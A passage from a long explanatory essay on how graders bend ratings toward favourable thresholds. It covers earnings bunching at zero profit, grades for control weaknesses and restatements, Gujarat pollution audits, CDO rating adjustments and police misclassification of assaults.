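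NIST's backlog began in early 2024, so a fall in the share of flaws with two scores could explain part of the improvement. This is uncertain because NIST also processed a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. Comparing only flaws that both the CNA and the NVD scored after January 2025 would settle the question, but the paper does not do this. Longer descriptions do not fully explain the improvement either, because among flaws with descriptions of 10 to 30 words, identical texts received conflicting scores more often after 2025 than before.

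A request by email is also a weaker check than routine scoring because, like an appeal against a failed scan, it is one-sided. A researcher or maintainer who dislikes a vendor's score may write to NIST, but a company that has more time to fix a flaw because of a low score has no reason to. The company's scanner may look the flaw up in the NVD and find only the vendor's score, which someone reading the dashboard could easily mistake for the NVD's own.

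## Accounting thresholds and the grading of errors and control weaknesses

Since the 1990s, accounting researchers have looked for clustering beside a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues did not test for. In accounting, the threshold is a profit of zero. A small loss and a small profit may differ by very little money, but a company that reports the profit can expect better terms from suppliers and lenders and a higher share price. The managers who prepare the figure therefore benefit from a higher one.

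The long debate over these results is a good guide to what can be proved from a cluster of results beside a threshold, even though profits are not severity ratings. US companies also grade weaknesses in their financial controls and errors in accounts they have already published, much as security teams grade flaws. In both cases the company proposes the grade, and a milder one can let it avoid a public announcement.

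### Too few small losses

Earnings management is managers' use of discretion to make reported earnings reach a target. They can do this through accounting estimates. A company that sells on credit has to estimate how much its customers will never pay, and an estimate that is $10 lower makes this year's profit $10 higher. Accountants call entries like this, which make up the difference between profit and cash flow, accruals. Managers can also change the business itself, for example by putting off an advertising campaign until the next financial year, and neither method necessarily breaks a rule.

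Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They found the same pattern in changes from the previous year's profit, with unusually few small decreases and unusually many small increases. An excess of results just on the favourable side of a threshold is called bunching.

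The test for it is simple. Companies differ greatly in size, so researchers usually divide each company's profit by its stock market value at the start of the year and sort the results into narrow intervals, often 0.005 wide. For a company worth $200 million, the interval just below zero covers losses of up to $1 million. The researchers then compare the number of companies in that interval with the average of its two neighbours:

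SD = [N₋₁ − ½(N₋₂ + N₁)] ÷ s

Here N₋₁ is the number of companies in the loss interval next to zero, N₋₂ the number in the loss interval below it and N₁ the number in the first profit interval. The standard error, s, measures how much the difference would vary by chance. It equals √[N p₋₁(1 − p₋₁) + ¼N(p₋₂ + p₁)(1 − p₋₂ − p₁)], where N is the total number of companies and p₋₂, p₋₁ and p₁ are the shares in each interval. An SD below about −2 would be unusual if the distribution were smooth.

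Suppose a sample has 5,000 companies, with 100 in each of these three intervals before anyone manages earnings. Forty of the companies with small losses then manage their earnings to report small profits. The counts become 100, 60 and 140, and SD is about −5.6, so the test detects the bunching easily. But the expected number of small losses is now 120, the average of 100 and 140, which implies that 60 are missing when only 40 companies moved. The estimate is too high because those 40 companies also raised the small-profit count used to calculate the expected number. In a sample of 20,000 companies with the same proportions, SD would be −11.1, although managers were no more likely to avoid a loss.

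Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, criticise the test on both grounds. They instead draw a smooth curve through the profits and losses around zero and measure how far the actual counts depart from it. By this method, about half of the small losses one would expect among US companies before 1995 were missing. That isn't an estimate of how many managers turned a loss into a profit. The excess of small profits was smaller in percentage terms than the shortage of small losses, from which Chardonnens and colleagues infer that the missing losses did not all become small profits. (The two percentages have different bases, so the inference is a loose one.)

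### Arguments over the cause

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that researchers' own choices could affect the shape of the earnings distribution. One such choice was dividing earnings by market value. A company that earns one cent per share and trades at $4 has a scaled profit of 0.0025, which falls in the first profit interval. Investors tend to value loss-making companies differently, so a company that loses one cent per share might trade at only $1.50. Its scaled loss is 0.0067, which is too large for the first loss interval. If this happens often, a gap appears just below zero without any manager manipulating earnings.

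Sample selection can have a similar effect. A study limited to companies that analysts follow may leave out more loss-makers than profit-makers. Durtschi and Easton concluded that the shape of the distribution is not by itself evidence of earnings management.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the critics had shown that other research designs make the gap vanish, but not that scaling or selection create it. When Durtschi and Easton looked at profits without dividing by company size, they used the same interval width for every company. In the reply's data, which cover 1990 to 2009, the median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and nearly $2 billion in the largest. A difference in profit that is large for a small company is negligible for a large one, so an interval width that works for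 one hides the gap in the other. When Burgstahler and Chuk made the interval width proportional to company size, they found significant gaps in the three larger quarters and inconclusive results in the smallest.

Some studies have found gaps in measures of profit that managers have a reason to manage, but none in closely related measures where the reason is weak or absent. This difference would be hard to explain by scaling or selection, since both measures go through the same arithmetic.

 

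Researchers still cannot use the gap to identify the companies responsible, as Burgstahler and Chuk acknowledge. Nor can they use it to distinguish accounting tricks from extra sales work in December.

Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, tested whether managers turn small losses into small profits by stretching accounting estimates. They estimated how much of each company's accruals its sales, equipment and earlier accruals could explain, and treated the rest as discretionary. If managers were stretching estimates, companies with small profits should have had larger discretionary accruals than companies with small losses, but both groups had high ones. The gap between the numbers of small profits and small losses was also no smaller among companies whose discretionary accruals had lowered their profits. Even the fullest version of the model explained only about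 a fifth of the variation in accruals, so it could have missed some manipulation, although it did detect cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had alleged that a company inflated its profits.

A newer approach uses the fact that an estimate that raises this year's profit lowers a later year's. If a company underestimates unpaid bills by $10 this year, a later year's profit will be $10 lower. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) compared companies that met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts exactly, or beat them by a cent, with companies that missed by one or two cents. Profits were less persistent among the companies that had just met or beaten the forecast, and higher accrual expenses in later periods accounted for the difference. This pattern doesn't establish motive, but it is more informative than a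 gap because it points to a method of raising reported profit.

Gerakos and colleagues see little consensus on how to interpret the evidence. They cite Ball (2013), who thinks accounting academics are badly wrong to believe that earnings management is "rife". Ball finds it odd that professors could detect with public data what auditors, who have access to far more information, apparently cannot.

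Surveys give more direct evidence of motive. In one by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), 78% of finance executives said they would take real actions, such as delaying spending, to avoid uneven results. Executives also said that reaching targets builds credibility with investors and supports the share price. They reasoned in part that investors expect any healthy company to be able to find the last cent or two needed to reach its target, so a narrow miss suggests hidden trouble. These answers show that the motive exists, but they concern spending more than accounting entries and don't show what any particular company did.

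### When the threshold lost some of its force

If managers bunch their results just above a threshold because of the consequences of missing it, the bunching should shrink when those consequences weaken or when cheating becomes harder. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, seemed to offer a test because it tightened the oversight of auditors and made managers report on their financial controls. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap at zero earnings disappeared soon after the Act and did not return.

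Chardonnens and colleagues think the dotcom boom partly explains the timing. Many internet companies that went public in the late 1990s had almost no sales and very high valuations. A company worth $500 million that lost $2 million had a scaled loss of 0.004, which put it in the smallest loss interval. Companies like this filled the gap without any change in how other managers behaved. The table averages the paper's yearly figures for companies with sales of more than $2 million.

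| Years | Expected small losses that were missing |
|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 52% |
| 1995–2001 | 30% |
| 2002–2011 | 19% |
| 2012–2019 | 9% |

Individual years differ widely from the averages. In 2010, 41% of the expected small losses were missing, while in 2019 there were 29% more than expected. Even so, the decline clearly began before the Act. One possible cause is a change in the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules. Until 1995, positive income was an important condition for staying listed. The exchange then began to accept other measures, so a small loss became less of a threat to a company's listing. Chardonnens and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but could not establish it.

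Managers may also have shifted their attention from reporting a profit to meeting analysts' forecasts. Dechow and colleagues found that the gap at zero profit had been shrinking while the gap at analysts' forecasts grew.

Audits may matter too. US companies must have their annual accounts audited, but not their quarterly ones. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025, *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*) covers 1980 to 2020 and reports that the gap in quarterly profits persisted after the Act and shrank less than the gap in annual profits. One would expect this if auditors restrain managers. However, quarterly accounts also depend more heavily on estimates, and other changes in the same years could have contributed to the difference.

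### Three grades of control weakness

A financial control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors in the accounts, such as a rule that the clerk who adds a supplier to the payment system must not approve that supplier's invoices. When a control is missing or does not work, US companies and their auditors assign the problem one of three grades.

| Grade | Definition | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
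| Deficiency | The control does not allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | The board's audit committee and the auditor |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Investors, through the company's public reports |

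A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and management may not call them effective if it knows of even one material weakness. The outside auditor must also give a separate opinion at larger companies, but management's assessment is the only formal verdict at smaller ones.

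The grade depends on what could go wrong, so a company can have a material weakness without having made an error. This makes the grade easy to dispute. If one clerk can both add suppliers and pay them, a finance director may argue that the flaw is only a significant deficiency because a monthly review of payments would catch any large fraud. A security team makes the same kind of argument when it says that a firewall makes a flaw less serious, and either argument may be correct.

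To find out how often companies miss or understate these weaknesses, researchers need cases where the weakness later came to light. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to restate their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the proportion fell over time. In a later study by Rice, Weber and Wu, reported by Global Compliance News (2015), 134 of the 659 companies (about 20%) that announced restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010 had reported a material weakness beforehand.

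Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, used a large audit firm or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. Companies were more likely to report one if they were in financial distress, had previously reported weaknesses or restated their accounts, or had recently changed managers or auditors, or if their auditor had put in more effort.

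A company may not report a weakness because nobody found it or because somebody found it and gave it a lower grade, and these results fit both explanations. More audit effort should uncover more weaknesses. But a company about to borrow or sell shares has no obvious reason to be worse at finding weaknesses, and it has more to lose from disclosing them. New managers might look harder and also have less reason to protect earlier assessments. The researchers could not see the grades that companies had considered internally, so the results are consistent with a motive to downgrade, but no downgrade was directly observed.

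Rice, Weber and Wu also found that penalties were more likely for restating companies that "have previously reported control weaknesses", in the American Accounting Association's summary, than for those that had kept quiet. A manager who has disclosed a weakness cannot easily claim later to have been unaware of it.

All the companies in this study had restated their accounts, so the weakness came to light in every case, yet those that had not disclosed it earlier faced no extra penalty. If that finding holds, better detection alone would not deter companies from staying silent. However, the companies that disclosed may have had worse problems, which would have attracted penalties anyway. The comparison shows that managers had a reason to prefer the lower grade, but not that they acted on it.

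### Restatement or quiet revision

Companies also grade errors in their published accounts. *Evaluating and correcting financial statement errors*, a guide from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, explains that a company must evaluate its errors individually and in aggregate before it decides how to correct them. Management makes the judgement, which has three possible outcomes, and the auditor and audit committee review it.

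| Label | When it applies | What investors see |
|---|---|---|
| Full restatement ("Big R") | The error is material to an earlier period | A separate filing, Form 8-K, which warns them not to rely on the old accounts, followed by corrected accounts |
| Revision ("little r") | The error is immaterial to the earlier periods, but correcting it all now, or leaving it, would materially distort the current one | Corrected past figures in the next regular report |
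| Out-of-period adjustment | The error is immaterial to the earlier periods and the current one | An entry in the current figures |

Suppose a company reported a profit of $100 million in each of the last three years, but left out $2 million of costs each time. If it decides that 2% of a year's profit is immaterial, it need not restate. But charging all $6 million to this year would cut this year's profit by 6%, which it may consider material. In that case, it revises the old figures in its next report. If it could persuade its auditor that 6% is also immaterial, it could record the $6 million this year as an out-of-period adjustment.

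The SEC staff advises companies to consider more than an error's percentage size when judging materiality, including whether it turned a loss into a profit or raised managers' pay. Even a tiny error could therefore be material if it lifted a company's earnings just above zero.

*Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that full restatements have become much rarer and that companies are now more likely to correct errors through revisions. SEC staff found that the total number of restatements fell between 2013 and 2020, while the share that were revisions rose to about 76%, according to Grant Thornton's *SEC staff issues statement on assessing materiality*. The rising share does not show that anyone relabelled an error. For example, if a market had 300 full restatements and 300 revisions in one year, and better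 controls later cut full restatements to 95 while revisions stayed at 300, revisions would rise from 50% to 76% of the total even if no error was relabelled.

The staff had read companies' reasoning, and some of the analyses appeared to them to be biased towards a "little r" conclusion. This is better evidence of motive than the share or any other count of labels, because it concerns the arguments behind particular grades. But it is a regulator's impression of some cases, with no figure for how many, and a writer can favour a convenient answer without noticing.

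Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021), in *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, examined corrections of errors that companies had called immaterial, including both revisions and out-of-period adjustments. These corrections have become more common since about 2004. The researchers found that they were associated with later errors, both material and immaterial, later disclosures of material weaknesses, and later letters from the SEC questioning a company's filings. According to the University of Arizona (2021), Choudhary said that immaterial errors are "an equal or better indicator" of potential reporting or audit problems than material errors that companies correct by restatement.

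An error and the control weakness that let it through can deserve different grades. If a clerk who manages both suppliers and payments accidentally pays one invoice twice, the error may be trivial, but the same weakness could have let through a fraud of any size. An honest company would rate the error low and the weakness high. The finding by Choudhary and colleagues therefore does not show that many of the "immaterial" errors were really material, or that managers chose the milder label out of self-interest. It does show that anyone who ignores findings with a low grade will miss useful warnings, regardless of who set the grade or why.

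### The same consequence for both labels

In October 2022 the SEC adopted a rule that removes one reason to prefer a revision to a full restatement. US law already required chief executives and finance chiefs to repay bonuses after a restatement, but only if it resulted from misconduct. The new rule directs stock exchanges to make listed companies recover, or "claw back", pay that current and former executive officers received because of wrong figures, regardless of fault. It applies to both full restatements and revisions, and covers the three financial years before the company had to correct the accounts. Companies had to adopt a recovery policy by December 1, 2023.

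Suppose the chief executive of the company with the missing costs earned a $400,000 bonus for each year in which profit reached $99 million. The company reported a profit of $100 million in each of the three years, but the true figure was $98 million, so none of the three bonuses was due. The company must now recover the $1.2 million whether it restates or revises. The choice between the two no longer affects the chief executive's bonus, but a restatement still brings the public warning and may lead to lawsuits and a lower share price.

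Out-of-period adjustments are still outside the rule, because they do not change accounts already published. The threshold for losing a bonus has thus moved down from the line between restatement and revision to the line between revision and adjustment. An executive who once had a reason to argue that an error was immaterial to past years now has a reason to argue that it is immaterial to this year as well. An auditor has a good reply in the guidance on managers' pay, since the $1.2 million is itself a sign that the error was material. A company can also avoid the issue by not tying executives' pay to financial results, for example by granting shares that they receive just for staying.

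The SEC staff's figures end in 2020, and the study by Choudhary and colleagues appeared a year before the SEC adopted the rule, so neither can show whether the rule changed the labels. A convincing test would compare companies whose bonuses depended on the misstated figure with companies whose bonuses did not, before and after the end of 2023. If pay influences the label, out-of-period adjustments should have become more common in the first group only.

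The cover of a US annual report now has one box for companies to tick if the accounts correct an error in earlier accounts, and another if the correction required them to work out whether executives owed money back. Companies do not have to tick either box for out-of-period adjustments, so to collect data on them, researchers would have to search the notes to the accounts, where companies may not mention the smallest ones.

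## Raters paid by those they rate: pollution audits and bond ratings

A company's auditor reviews how the company grades its errors and control weaknesses, but the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who insists on the harsher grade may lose the client. Factories in India and the banks that created complex bonds also chose and paid the people who rated them. Researchers in both fields could compare the published result with a second figure for the same factory or bond, but accounting researchers usually don't have a second figure.

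### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards are that auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports.

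*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

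The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
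- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

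Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reported readings with independent ones in both groups.

The legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boilers, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were above it. Of the repeat readings, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

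The repeat readings did not bunch just below the limit, as they would have if the bunching in the auditors' reports had an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply or the regulator choosing a limit that most of them could just meet. The repeat readings also included more very low values than the auditors' reports. Duflo and colleagues suggest that some auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very clean chimney.

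Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but 56% of the repeat readings were. The new system cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 81%, to about 5. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

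### Cleaner plants with worse compliance figures

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

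The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, and many of them remained above the limit. This is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limit. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up less than 10% of its actions when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when a reading was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so the threshold that affected its behaviour was much higher than the legal one.

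Plants under the new system polluted less, but the reform would have looked like a failure if judged by reported compliance. Auditors reported 83% of readings as compliant under the old system and 68% under the new one.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would not work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would attract business even if someone repeated their readings. If nobody checked the readings, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and also accept a side payment from the plant.

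Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began. This is some evidence that accuracy pay affected what auditors reported. However, at the start of the second year the researchers also reassigned auditors and showed them their first-year accuracy scores, and either change could have contributed to the jump.

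The evidence on repeat readings is also tentative. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise visit. The experiment rules out that auditors became honest just because they earned more, since audit firms with plants in both groups had the extra income but still reported differently between the groups.

The results cover two years in one state. Over a longer period, auditors might have found ways to collude with the people who repeated their readings.

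### Why a top bond rating was valuable

The raters in the second case worked for credit rating agencies, which grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) holds a pool of loans or bonds and pays for them by selling its own debt in slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first and losses fall first on the bottom tranche, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. But a larger top tranche has less debt beneath it to absorb losses, so the agency has to decide how much of the deal to rate AAA, the highest grade.

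Rules set outside the agencies made that grade valuable. Many pension funds and other investors had rules that let them buy only highly rated debt, and US banks needed less capital to hold it. Under rules that took effect in 2002, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of securitised debt rated AAA or AA, but $8 for every $100 rated BBB, two grades below AA. For banks, a drop from AAA to AA therefore mattered less than a drop from either to a lower grade.

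The bank arranging a CDO had its own reasons to want an AAA rating. The sale documents typically made certain ratings a condition of issuing the debt, so a bank that missed one had to redesign the deal. In the sample from an early version of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), AAA tranches paid investors an average of 0.34 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, while AA tranches paid 0.65 above it. On $500 million of debt, the difference is about $1.6 million a year.

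The bank could also run the agency's software before asking for a rating. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

### Model results and published ratings

The agency's model simulated losses on the pool of loans. For each rating, the agency set a maximum probability of default, which for a seven-year AAA tranche at the agency Fitch was 0.08%. The analyst then found the loss that the pool would exceed with only that probability, called the scenario default rate. If this was 30%, the model supported an AAA tranche of up to 70% of the deal. Griffin and Tang compared this share with the share that actually received an AAA rating:

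adjustment = actual AAA share − (100% − scenario default rate).

If 80% of this deal were rated AAA, the adjustment would be +10 percentage points. The researchers calculated adjustments for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies, which they do not name.

The model supported an average AAA share of 63.4%, but the actual average was 75.5%. This difference of 12.1 percentage points made the AAA tranches about 19% larger than the model allowed. Of the adjustments, 84% were upward. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the adjustments raised the average AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while deals in the top fifth had almost no adjustment. The final version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports the same pattern.

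A large adjustment does not prove bias. An agency that knew its model was too harsh on certain deals would also make the largest additions where the model's result was lowest. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, because any error that lowers the model's figure automatically increases the adjustment.

The agencies defended using judgment. Fitch's published method describes a rating as the result of a formal committee process and "not simply model output", and Moody's gave a similar account of its own committees. A deal might have an experienced manager, insurance or an emergency line of credit that the main model left out. Deven Sharma, president of the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. Although one analyst had written of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it", the SEC had found few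 embarrassing emails among the more than two million it examined from the industry.

If judgment added useful information, the adjustments should have reflected features that make a deal safer, and deals with large upward adjustments should not have done worse later. Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. Deals with more collateral relative to their debt received smaller adjustments, the opposite of what one would expect.

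Deals with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely by July 2009. With the full set of controls, each extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by about a fifth. This is evidence against the agencies' defence, but a downgrade is another opinion from a rating agency, not a measured loss. The agencies may have relied more heavily on their models after the crisis began, which would have led them to downgrade the most adjusted deals even if the loans in those deals had performed no worse than others. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have missed a factor the agency considered.

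The adjustments do not explain why mortgage-related deals did so badly. These deals had the smallest average adjustment but the highest share of downgrades.

| What the CDO held | Average adjustment, percentage points | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 10.4 | 24% |
| Loans | 16.0 | 30% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 | 79% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 | 63% |

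The link between adjustments and downgrades comes from comparing deals of the same type. Differences between types more likely arose because the model's assumptions about mortgages were too optimistic, which the size of an adjustment does not measure.

The agency had also loosened the standard inside the model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's published default standard for AA. From about that month, new deals mostly met the AAA standard, but the agency kept using the looser one for older deals. Griffin and Tang conclude that, given both the adjustments and the looser standard, AAA tranches had on average the protection expected of BBB. The agency was stricter than its published standards for grades of BBB and below, but those grades made up only about 5% of the rated debt.

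### Two departments and competing agencies

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closer to using a second, independent rating by comparing the assumptions of two departments within one agency. The ratings division rated new deals, and the surveillance department monitored them afterwards. The two had different financial incentives, and the ratings division's assumptions were more favourable. Changes in the asset pool, long gaps between reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. Deals that had received more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later.

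Competition can raise published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies would rate 60%, 65% and 70% of the same deal AAA, the bank can hire the third, and investors then see only the most generous opinion. *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011) describes this practice among banks that sold securities backed by commercial mortgages.

An agency that expects to lose business this way may also raise its own rating. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Banning certain agencies from a deal would not remove this pressure if the bank could still choose among the rest.

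Who pays the rater may matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### Bias that raters do not notice

An auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows that the reading is false, but an analyst who gives a deal extra credit for a good manager may sincerely believe the deal deserves it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their knowing it.

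Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this first with 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor judged five accounting cases for which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told the company had hired them, and half were told they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. No real client or fee was involved.

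The auditors had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. The company's auditors also put more favourable values on the disputed items, but that difference was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, 112 members of the public acted as buyers and sellers of a fictional company or as their agents. After advising their side, the agents gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value and could earn $3 for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents' estimates averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents' averaged $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million, although their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

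Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the result and some the chance of future business. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. But each of the six combinations of role and payment had only about nine agents, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. In a third experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and there was still a gap of about $5 million between the two sides.

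These results suggest that stronger penalties may do little about sincere bias, because people who believe their own ratings do not expect to be caught cheating. The results are compatible with the apparent success of paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat, because a second person can remeasure a plant's pollution and show that the first reading was wrong, whereas even experts disagree about a company's value. The Gujarat auditors also no longer depended on the plant for work, while the laboratory participants had all just spent time helping one side.

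### What fee studies can and cannot test

Many accounting firms also sell their audit clients tax advice and other services. Critics feared that this income would make auditors reluctant to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant association between auditors' willingness to give this warning and their non-audit, audit or total fees. One explanation is that auditors who stay silent about a failing client risk lawsuits and a damaged reputation, which could cost them more than they earn in fees.

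*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* reports a similar result for manufacturers in financial difficulty. Fees for nonaudit services had no significant link with the warnings, and companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive one. But Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found fewer warnings at distressed companies in Australia that bought more nonaudit services, and Rice and Weber found that nonaudit fees were associated with unreported control weaknesses.

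These associations do not show whether the fees changed an auditor's judgment. An auditor who has advised a company on tax may know more about its prospects and correctly decide that no warning is needed. A company with serious problems may also need a longer and more expensive audit, which would link high audit fees with warnings even if the fees did not influence the opinion.

The right to choose the auditor may matter more than the amount paid. The American Accounting Association describes a study of distressed US companies, most of which shopped around for a favourable audit opinion. Shopping around made them less likely to receive a going-concern warning, while misstatements in their accounts increased.

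DeFond and colleagues compared auditors who earned more from their clients with auditors who earned less, but the clients had chosen all of them. If every auditor softens opinions slightly to keep clients, the size of the fee may not predict which opinions are soft. In Gujarat, an auditor paid 20,000 rupees and one paid 30,000 both had a reason to please the plant, so comparing their fees might have shown no effect even though false reports of compliance were common.

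The Gujarat experiment could detect this shared bias because it changed who chose and paid the auditor, and because the repeat readings gave an independent measure of actual pollution. Existing records could not easily have provided the same comparison, because in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

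## Police forces that recorded serious crimes as minor ones

Pollution auditors and rating agencies rate other organisations, but police forces grade the crimes in their own areas. Politicians, newspapers and senior officers then judge the forces by the totals. If an officer records a stabbing as a minor assault, the report stays on file but the crime is left out of the serious-crime total, which is the figure most people look at.

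In 1994 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat, a management system in which senior officers hold regular meetings to question commanders about the crime figures for their areas. It concentrates on "index" crimes, a national list of serious offences that includes murder, robbery and burglary. Of the 166 US police agencies that answered a 2011 survey, 79% used CompStat, according to *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014). Forces in England and Wales had numerical targets for reducing crime. Under both systems, the commanders' own staff decided how to record each crime. The psychologist Donald Campbell had warned in 1976 that the more people use a statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

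### Assaults in Los Angeles

The FBI's rules classify an assault as aggravated, rather than simple, if the attacker uses or threatens to use a dangerous weapon, if the victim suffers a serious injury such as a broken bone or a wound that needs stitches, or, in a few cases, if the attacker clearly meant to cause such an injury. Only aggravated assaults count towards the city's main crime figures.

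In August 2014 the Los Angeles Times reported that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in a single year. Had the LAPD classified them correctly, its count of aggravated assaults would have been 14% higher. The department examined 200 of the newspaper's cases and agreed that most were misclassified, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015). The department added that its own audits had found similar error rates, and that a steady error rate would not distort the trends it had announced.

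The Los Angeles Police Department's *Crime Classification Audit* (2015) reviewed 501 reports from 2014 that staff had filed as aggravated assaults and 523 that they had filed as simple assaults. About 6% of the aggravated assault reports should have been filed as simple, and about 8% of the simple assault reports should have been filed as aggravated. The audit concluded that the department "did well".

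But the department had recorded 3.6 times as many simple assaults as aggravated ones, so similar percentages meant very different numbers of errors. Applying the audit's rates to the whole year gives these estimates:

| | Recorded as aggravated | Recorded as simple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really aggravated | 9,646 | 2,968 | 12,614 |
| Really simple | 616 | 34,127 | 34,743 |
| Total | 10,262 | 37,095 | 47,357 |

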